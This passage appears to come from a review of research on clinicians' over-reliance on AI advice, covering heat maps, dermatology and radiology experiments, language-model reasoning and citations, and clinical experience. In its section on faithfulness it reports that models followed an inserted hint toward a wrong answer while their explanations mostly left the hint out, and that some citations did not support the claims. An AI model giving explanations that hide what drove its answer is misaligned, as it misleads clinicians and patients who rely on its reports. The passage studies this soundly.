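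Each participant received nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI predictions, the next six did, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

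The researchers trained the image models that made the predictions. Three of the six vignettes used a standard model, and the other three used a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. An illustration in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows the age-biased model's heat map highlighting bones, whose density indicates age, instead of the lungs.

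Without AI, the participants were right in 73.0% of assessments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to about 62% without heat maps and 64% with them. The difference was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the loss without heat maps was in specificity, as clinicians made commission errors by diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have.

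Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. That is reasonable given the average effect, but the confidence interval is wide. At its upper end, the heat maps would have recovered 7.2 of the 11.3 points lost, or nearly two-thirds. The experiment therefore rules out a full recovery but not a moderate benefit.

The study measured performance with wrong advice separately, but only as accuracy. Participants never answered the same vignette both before and after seeing the prediction, so the results don't show how many correct judgements they abandoned.

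The result still surprised the researchers. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that they had expected participants to notice the flaw, which seemed obvious to them because the model was focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Perhaps many participants didn't know how to read a heat map. Someone who thinks of it as decoration, or assumes that the software can detect pneumonia in ways a doctor can't, has no reason to object when it highlights a collarbone. One limitation, according to The Hospitalist, is that the study involved clinicians who make treatment decisions, and others might have understood the explanations better.

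### Experiments that found a benefit or no effect

The model that Chanda and colleagues built around the features dermatologists themselves use avoids much of this difficulty. In their 2024 experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles in three phases: alone, with the model's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation that listed features and outlined them on the image. The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and on moles) rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis alone. Adding the explanations raised it to 73.2%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. The explanations did increase clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system.

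Chanda and colleagues measured agreement with wrong advice separately and found that it rose from 63% without explanations to 67.9% with them. The increase of 4.8 points was not significant, but its interval, from −1.2 to 10.9, includes only small decreases. Agreement with all advice, right or wrong, rose significantly, by 2.4 points. The explanations always came last, so any change from practice or growing familiarity with the system would look like an effect of the explanations.

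The 2025 experiment had the same fixed order, with at least two weeks between phases. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with the new model's diagnosis and then with explanations as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a significant gain that amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

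This paper doesn't report how often dermatologists accepted wrong diagnoses. Its separate analysis of wrong predictions covers eye movements, which did not differ significantly between the phases. Among the 753 cases with usable eye-tracking data, dermatologists disagreed with the model 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The model scored 86.5% on the test set that supplied the images, so dermatologists could have raised their scores by agreeing with it more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

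The paper suggests several reasons why the second experiment found a benefit and the first didn't. The new model was more accurate, participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image, and the screen showed only the explanation with the highest model confidence. In the first experiment, the screen had listed everything the model detected, including features with low confidence.

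Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested a simpler explanation, a mark on the X-ray at the site of the abnormality. The 222 participants were radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from an AI system or a radiologist, so the study did not test a particular product. The marks improved accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians, which was just statistically significant. The radiologists' improvement of 3.41 points was not significant.

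The gap between 5.66 and 3.41 is small and the main regression didn't test it, so it is weak support for the title's suggestion that non-specialists benefited and specialists didn't. More importantly, the experiment can't measure over-reliance, because all the advice was correct. A mark that made physicians believe any advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same improvement.

### The count of 13 studies

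*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 review, includes 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, including Gaube's, had no effect in six, including Jabbour's, and worsened it in two. The two that found harm were a skin cancer experiment with 456 participants and an experiment with 30 optometrists, so a simple count of studies is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The review includes neither of Chanda and colleagues' experiments.

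The performance count also does not show what happened when the advice was wrong. Jackson and colleagues identify three studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Two of these are among the five in which explanations improved performance. In those two studies, accuracy rose while over-reliance grew, as in the earlier example with invented numbers.

One of the two is *Care to Explain?* by Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which 220 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays. It compared local explanations, which concern the particular patient, with global ones, which concern how the model works. Physicians performed better with local explanations. The researchers analyzed right and wrong advice separately, but their main measure was again performance, not how often physicians gave up a correct answer. If Jackson and colleagues are right, the more helpful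 kind of explanation could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 reported that explanations increased it. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two of those found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

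One of the two unfavourable results, from Bergomi and colleagues' test of an admission model, is weaker than it looks. Ten clinicians each rated ten predictions, five of them wrong, and agreed with 86% on average. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones. But every prediction came with explanations, so we can't tell whether the clinicians would have agreed less without them. The researchers also showed the correct predictions first, which may have built trust. They counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were surely debatable.

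A mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) had comparison groups. Ud Din and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because it used hand-designed explanations, but they describe it as the largest experiment of its type in their search, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

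### Possible reasons for the split

Explanations may simply make advice more persuasive. Suppose a clinician choosing between two diagnoses disagrees with the software in 100 cases, and explanations lead the clinician to accept an extra 10% of its answers in those cases, whether right or wrong. If the software is right in 70 of them, the clinician gains seven correct answers and loses three. If it is right in only 30, the clinician gains three and loses seven. The same explanations would improve accuracy in one experiment and reduce it in another, although the clinician is equally bad at telling right advice from wrong in both.

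This would explain the gain in Gaube's experiment, where the advice was always right, and the rise in agreement in the 2024 dermatology experiment. It fits Jabbour's results less well, because the averages there were slightly better with heat maps for both the standard and the biased model, although either difference could be due to chance.

Another possibility is that explanations reveal some errors but not others. In the maze experiments in the previous section, a wrong route was easy to see because it went straight through a wall. Clinical explanations sometimes make errors almost as easy to see. Radiologists in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer staging, could catch errors about individual lesions when the explanation marked the lesions on the scan. The marks didn't help them assess how the system had combined the lesions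 into a stage. Researchers who report only overall accuracy will therefore get different results depending on which mistakes their system makes.

The type of explanation may matter for the same reason. Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistently positive results for explanations that invite comparison, such as similar cases and counterfactuals. Heat maps were popular with clinicians but did poorly in the better experiments. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Accuracy was 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction, which was not a significant improvement. Nearly a third of the changes they made because of the heat map were for the worse.

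The evidence for explanations that prompt comparison is weaker than the review's summary suggests. The strongest study had 118 participants who weren't medical experts, and measured their trust and satisfaction among other things. The two studies that found protection against wrong advice were small. One showed 16 clinicians similar cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. These studies are too small to show whether people who have to weigh two possibilities think more for themselves than people looking at a heat map, though the idea is plausible.

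Expertise is the other common suggestion, but the findings conflict. In the 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) gained slightly more from explanations. The researchers found no such relationship in 2025, when they measured experience in years. In Prinster's study, only the experts benefited from explanations when the AI was uncertain. Gaube's results tended toward the opposite pattern.

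These findings might be compatible if different explanations require different knowledge. A mark on an X-ray shows a non-radiologist something they might have missed and needs little interpretation. A list of dermoscopic features is useful only to someone who can recognize them. Chanda and colleagues similarly note that their own system disproportionately benefits clinicians who are familiar with its terms.

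### Does opacity itself increase over-reliance?

Opacity may increase over-reliance even if adding explanations doesn't reduce it. A heat map, for example, leaves most of the model's workings hidden. If clinicians accept as much wrong advice with a heat map as without one, the reason may be that the advice is still opaque.

A fair test of whether opacity amplifies automation bias would use advice whose basis clinicians can fully understand, and hide that basis from half of them. The 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues comes closest, because the listed features actually determined the diagnosis. Clinicians agreed with slightly less of the wrong advice when they couldn't see those features. The phases ran in a fixed order, so the result isn't conclusive, but it doesn't support the idea that opacity amplifies the bias. The best support still comes from the maze studies, although their participants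 weren't clinicians and the explanation made errors obvious to anyone.

Opacity can also make clinicians ignore advice. Jackson and colleagues suggest that users may be less willing to accept recommendations from AI than from older decision support because AI is more complex and opaque. Radiologists in the PET-CT study often said the system was hard to trust because they did not understand how it reached its decisions. If distrust leads clinicians to discount all advice, opacity will reduce over-reliance, but patients will also lose the benefit of correct recommendations. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists missed far more right answers by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice.

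Explanations don't always overcome this reluctance. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2020 deployment in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions of COVID-19 pneumonia with Grad-CAM heat maps while treating real patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, so a lack of explanation can't have been the only obstacle. The physicians also weren't over-relying on the system, since they ignored it.

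The second claim, that explanations reduce over-reliance, has been tested more directly, and most of the tests did not support it. Heat maps did not significantly help against biased predictions in Jabbour's experiment or wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. Features chosen by dermatologists did not reduce agreement with wrong diagnoses. In three of the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, explanations increased the acceptance of wrong advice. The exceptions are the two small studies in which clinicians compared cases or weighed opposing evidence.

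## Reasoning and citations supplied by language models

Language models can answer a clinical question in full sentences, give reasons and list sources. Suppose a doctor describes a breathless patient and the model suggests a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. It cites the patient's fast pulse, surgery two weeks ago and clear chest X-ray. Reading this explanation takes no special training, unlike reading a heat map, and it seems to show the basis of the advice.

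The advice can still be opaque. A language model produces its reasons as it produces all its text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often have the model write out its steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning, because this tends to make the answers more accurate. The steps can influence the answer, since later text depends on earlier text, but they may not, and they may leave out other things that influenced it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that some products hide the steps from users, show a summary written by a smaller model or display only a label such as "analysing".

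A language model's reasons are faithful if they reflect what actually produced its answer. Even if they are unfaithful, a doctor can judge them as an argument for the diagnosis by checking the facts they cite, such as the patient's pulse, surgery and X-ray. But they are useful as a description of how the model works only if they are faithful, so a doctor needs faithful reasons to find out whether the model relied on something it shouldn't have.

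### Testing whether the stated reasons drive the answer

Researchers can test faithfulness without inspecting a model's internals by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the part of the question that each reason relied on. The researchers then blacked out one quoted part at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these redactions changed the answer.

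Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models often justify answers after the fact. But the test is harsh, because the remaining findings can still support the original answer. In the embolism case, the surgery and the clear X-ray point to a clot even without the fast pulse, so a careful human would usually give the same answer too. The researchers also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only eight wrong answers. Across all questions, the deletions slightly lowered each model's accuracy.

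Their second test is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line to the question stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' almost never did. Following the hint is arguably reasonable, since a user who states the answer may well know it, but leaving it out of the explanation is harder to defend. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis and asks for an opinion might get the same diagnosis back, supported by the patient's findings, and take it for independent confirmation. The experiment didn't test suggestions this mild.

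According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' answers could depend on biasing features that their explanations never mentioned. But when Afolabi and colleagues tested one such feature, example questions in which the right answer was always option B, it had almost no effect on the newer models.

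Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar deletion test on six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma-27B, with 150 exam questions. Deleting a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was lower for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), which the researchers call a paradox and attribute to shortcuts. A less worrying explanation is that easy questions tend to contain more clues to the same answer, while on a hard question where two options are nearly tied, almost any edit can change the answer. Consistent with this, the rate rose with the difficulty of the question.

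They also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8% on average. Treating a second model's agreement as confirmation of the first one's reasoning would therefore be unwise. However, when the researchers repeated the same question to a single model, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so some of the mismatch between models may come from wording.

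These tests show that a clinician can't rely on a model's stated reasons to reveal what influenced it, but they don't show how those reasons affect the clinician.

### Radiologists and three kinds of advice from GPT-4

The most direct evidence comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and one or two scans. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses with no time limit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed.

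The first kind was a bare answer, though GPT-4 often added a brief rationale or repeated details of the case. The second was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, and the third was a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The table compares each group with the 24 radiologists who had no AI, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

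| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% (first on list) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that significantly improved accuracy. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with it than with the bare answer and 9.7 points higher than with the ranked list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

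The last column doesn't support that conclusion when step-by-step reasoning is compared with a bare answer. GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in four cases, and its reasoning was faulty in all four, so radiologists could have noticed an error each time. Those who saw this reasoning still followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as those given a bare answer with hardly any reasoning. When the diagnosis and explanation were both right, both groups followed the advice about 90% of the time. The groups differed when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was faulty, with radiologists following the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with a bare answer.

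Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason, compared with 15 when it wasn't. If radiologists adopt correct diagnoses 90% of the time, one more correct diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points of accuracy gained over the answer alone.

The researchers tried to remove this difference with a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and it still favoured step-by-step reasoning over both other formats. They also restricted the comparison to cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a bare answer, 95.8% with a ranked list and 94.0% with reasoning, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and with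 accuracy that high, GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all of them. The restricted analysis therefore provides no clear evidence that reasoning improves accuracy, and almost no evidence about resistance to wrong advice.

The ranked list is the most worrying format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five options creates an illusion of completeness, so radiologists stop looking for others. That can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. The justifications may also have made the first option look stronger than it was. GPT-4's list mostly gave reasons in favour of a diagnosis, unlike explanations that also set out the evidence against it.

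Even the 80% figure needs caution, because the groups weren't judging the same mistakes. The first item on the list was wrong in seven cases, the bare answer in five and the answer with reasoning in four, and some wrong diagnoses may have been more plausible than others. The radiologists also gave only one answer per case, after seeing the advice, so the percentages measure agreement with wrong advice rather than negative consultations.

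### Written explanations in skin diagnosis and conversational systems

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a neural network diagnosed photographs of skin, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote explanations of the diagnoses. The explanations therefore could not have been faithful to the network's own reasoning. When the network labelled a harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V explained that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too.

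The researchers compared these explanations with heat maps, similar images and a prediction alone. Among 623 members of the public, written explanations increased the influence of both right and wrong predictions. They raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the network was right, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone, and lowered it by 21.1 points when the network was wrong, compared with 14.6.

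Among 153 primary care physicians, who had a harder task with free-text answers, wrong predictions barely changed accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues describe these physicians as resilient, but the physicians got only 11.5% of cases right on their own, so they had few right answers to lose, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another would not change their scores. The written explanations also gave the smallest improvement of the four formats, 17.7 points compared with about 26 for the prediction alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

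Whether physicians see the AI's advice before or after first answering may matter more for written explanations than for other kinds. Xu and colleagues showed some physicians the advice before they gave any answer. With written explanations, this raised the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. The increase was 19 percentage points, the largest for any format. They call such physicians deferential, but a physician who didn't recognize the condition would also fit the definition. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

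In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners used a prototype based on Docus.ai, a commercial conversational system, to diagnose lung conditions in 40 cases. The researchers varied whether the prototype explained its diagnosis with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. In half of the sessions, they made it give wrong suggestions more often.

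The format had no significant effect on accuracy, which ranged from 95.5% to 97.3%. Lower reliability reduced accuracy from 97.5% to 95.5% and increased the average time per case from 88 to 102 seconds. With decision trees, the time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. Doctors may have checked more once they noticed errors, as one would expect if checking is a choice. They gave highlighted text the highest trust ratings, and those who preferred it described it as the most familiar format.

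This experiment was unlikely to detect a difference in over-reliance. Doctors studied each case for up to 90 seconds before seeing the advice and then chose from three answers, so they made few mistakes in any condition. The results also combine cases where the suggestion was right with cases where it was wrong, and every suggestion came with an explanation.

Other trials provide less evidence. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors. Qazi and colleagues found that flawed suggestions from a language model reduced the accuracy of physicians who had received AI training, but their trial did not compare different explanations.

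### Citations that do not support the answer

Like a model's stated reasons, its citations can be unfaithful, although they let a clinician read the source without knowing how the model works. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and passes the most relevant passages to the language model, which writes an answer and lists passages as its sources. The model generates this list too, so it can include a passage that did not influence the answer.

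A citation can also be real and still not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited biomedical citations from three open-weight models and found that nearly all the cited papers and trials existed. But of 3,342 existing sources cited by DeepSeek-V4, 41% fully supported the claim they were cited for, 46% supported part of it and 13% didn't support it at all. Another language model made these judgements from titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full text. Developers can require word-for-word quotes, which software can check against the source, but a person or program still has to judge whether a genuine quote supports the claim, as the method in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) illustrates.

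In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how citations affect physicians' decisions. Their system, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gave the ten best passages to Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

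Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. These physicians were much more willing to change their answers, both wrong and right, than the dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues. Their decisions depended strongly on how they had rated the citations.

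| Physician's rating | Wrong at first, adopted right advice | Right at first, kept the answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No citation supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The experiment can't show that misleading citations caused physicians to give up right answers, because the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. The physicians themselves rated the citations, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted their own answer may have read the passage generously and also been readier to switch. Another may have decided to switch first and then rated the passage to match. The questions also differed. A wrong answer that is nearly right will tend to come with a closely related passage, and such an answer might have persuaded physicians without any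 citation.

The gap between 35% and 92% is too large to dismiss as chance, even with only 48 decisions, but its cause is uncertain. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the cause, in which researchers pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only match its topic or contradict it, or with no passage. The closest existing evidence is a study they cite in which even random citations increased non-experts' trust in a model's answers. That study did not measure reliance.

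It was reasonable for physicians to rely on supportive citations. In the 144 decisions in the table's first row, only the physician or only CORA was right at first, and CORA was right in 121 (84%). Physicians changed 93 wrong answers to right ones and 15 right answers to wrong ones. They finished with 101 right answers, but would have had 121 if they had always followed CORA. CORA was also right in 50 of the 75 such decisions in which physicians found no citation supportive. Physicians got more answers wrong by ignoring right advice than by accepting wrong advice.

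Citations probably get less attention in practice than they did in this study. The physicians had to rate every passage, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, and the researchers excluded questions for which CORA hadn't found enough evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which participants opened at least one of a model's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, 208 members of the public decided whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with the evidence one click away. They used the evidence less often when the system also gave a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

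### When reasons reveal an error

The checking rule, q × d × L > c, helps explain why written reasons can either encourage or discourage checking. They give the clinician specific findings to look up, which raises d, the chance that a check would reveal an error if there is one. But a fluent argument also makes the advice seem more likely to be right, which lowers q. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while q falls from 0.05 to 0.02. With L at 100, the expected benefit of checking drops from 3 to 1.8. If c is 2, the clinician stops checking, even though a check would now be more likely to reveal any error.

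Written reasons make some errors easy to find that a diagnosis alone would hide. If the model bases a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism on surgery that the patient never had, anyone who knows the patient or opens the record can see the mistake.

An explanation can also mislead when every statement in it is true. The model may describe the pulse, the surgery and the X-ray correctly but leave out a fever and a cough that point to early pneumonia. A doctor who verifies each stated reason will find them all true and may become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. GPT-4V's comment on the asymmetrical mole was misleading in a similar way. It would be more useful to check whether the same findings fit another diagnosis and which findings are missing, but the model's text doesn't prompt the doctor to do either. A citation that matches the topic but doesn't settle the question can mislead in the same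 way.

Clinicians sometimes defer to a model even when its explanation visibly conflicts with what they know. Lack and colleagues describe a study in paediatric care in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and responded that "the model must know something I don't". They argue that text resembling human thought makes a model appear to reason, and that people defer to it when they also believe it is superior. They recommend actively discouraging the practice of asking models to give users reasons.

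That goes further than the clinical evidence. Radiologists in Spitzer's experiment were no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came alone, and removing the reasons would also remove the chance to notice an invented surgery. The results so far are more concerning for ranked lists and for citations that only appear to support the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn users when its search found little and show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, but their experiment included neither feature.

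## Clinical experience and resistance to wrong advice

Research on automation bias uses "insufficient training" to mean either too little clinical experience or too little knowledge of the software. A first-year radiology resident may know exactly which scans confuse an AI system but need years of practice to reliably tell a harmless lump from a suspicious one. A radiologist with 20 years' experience may read scans very well without knowing that the developer never tested the software on patients with breast implants. That radiologist needs information about the software, which might take an hour to learn.

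Some papers compare clinicians by clinical experience but recommend training in AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, trainees did worse than qualified clinicians when the ADIS tool was wrong, and the paper recommends AI literacy training. But none of the participants had formal education in AI, so if the qualified clinicians really were better at resisting wrong advice, AI courses can't be the reason.

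### How clinical skill could help

Skilled clinicians can reach their own answer and compare it with the advice. A radiologist who recognizes a simple cyst has a reason to pause when the software rates it highly suspicious, but a resident who isn't sure what the shape is may not notice any conflict. In the checking rule, skill raises d, the chance that a check reveals an error, and lowers c, because an expert can often check just by looking again.

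Clinicians also need enough confidence to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong. In the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, less confident participants were more likely to change their answer when the AI disagreed with them, and those with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Confidence doesn't help clinicians who lack skill, because a clinician who is sure of a wrong answer will also reject useful corrections.

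Skill also makes over-reliance harder to measure. Suppose a specialist working alone would get 90 of 100 cases right and a trainee 50, and both then receive wrong advice on every case. If each keeps 80% of their right answers, the specialist finishes with 72 and the trainee with 40. The trainee's lower score suggests far more over-reliance, but both have an RSR of 80%.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

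*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on clinical experience and wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The screen could display a heat map, as the figures in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show. The experiment did not record what the radiologists would have answered without advice.

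| Experience | Radiologists | Right category after a correct suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 60 for the inexperienced group, but they still read only 45.5% of these mammograms correctly. That figure is a rough estimate because the group had only five members.

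The 60-point drop probably overstates how much the inexperienced radiologists over-relied on the suggestions. When the suggestions were correct, they did almost as well as the experts, which would be surprising without help. The correct suggestions had probably raised their scores, so part of the drop is the loss of that help. The radiologists also chose a different category for about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying.

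On a separate measure of bias, the suggestions also swayed more experienced radiologists less. When the suggested category was too high, the average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Ratings that are too high lead to unnecessary follow-up, so experience seems to have reduced commission errors.

The AI was simulated, so the experiment can't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the readings had no clinical consequences and that errors in 12 of 40 cases far exceed the rate of systems in clinical use. If the inexperienced radiologists reacted the same way to a system that was wrong 2% of the time, a drop of 60 points would mean about one fewer correct rating per 100 mammograms, compared with 18 fewer at the experiment's error rate. They might also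 react differently to a system that is rarely wrong, since people become suspicious when errors are frequent, though the ten correct suggestions at the start of the experiment encouraged trust.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment, which did measure unaided performance. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, but this increase in omission errors occurred among readers who interpret screening mammograms as part of their job.

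### Comparisons on the same cases

In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. Some of the marks were false alarms on harmless variations in the arteries. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

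The inexperienced and very experienced readers therefore started with the same number of correct ratings, but only the inexperienced readers abandoned theirs. Better initial ratings can't explain this difference. The inexperienced readers may have been less sure of their ratings. This comparison is the most direct evidence that experience protects against wrong advice, but with nine readers in total, one unusually suggestible person could account for much of the result.

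Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also kept the cases constant. They used ChatGPT-4 Turbo, an older model, to write 15 fictional breast imaging reports, which two radiologists checked. Each report had one version with a plausible cancer risk estimate and another with a badly wrong one, typically off by about 40 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents each read one version of every report and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

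The ten residents in their first three years of training chose correctly 77.3% of the time with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, chose correctly 90.7% of the time with a correct estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one. In cancer cases, where the wrong estimate understated the risk, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

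The same reports appeared in both versions, so harder cases can't explain the drop. But nobody worked without an estimate, so the 32 points again combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. The advanced residents hardly responded to either kind of advice. They also recognized the bad estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents gave them 3.

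Differences between the tasks may explain why residents resisted wrong advice almost completely when radiologists with over 15 years' experience did not. The residents read written descriptions of abnormalities that someone else had already found, so they only had to know what such findings mean, which a breast imaging rotation teaches. Dratsch's radiologists had to judge the images themselves, and even an expert can hesitate between two neighbouring categories. If so, experience protects clinicians on cases they can settle with confidence, but much less on the difficult ones, where they would most like help.

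### Autism, wound care and the wider evidence

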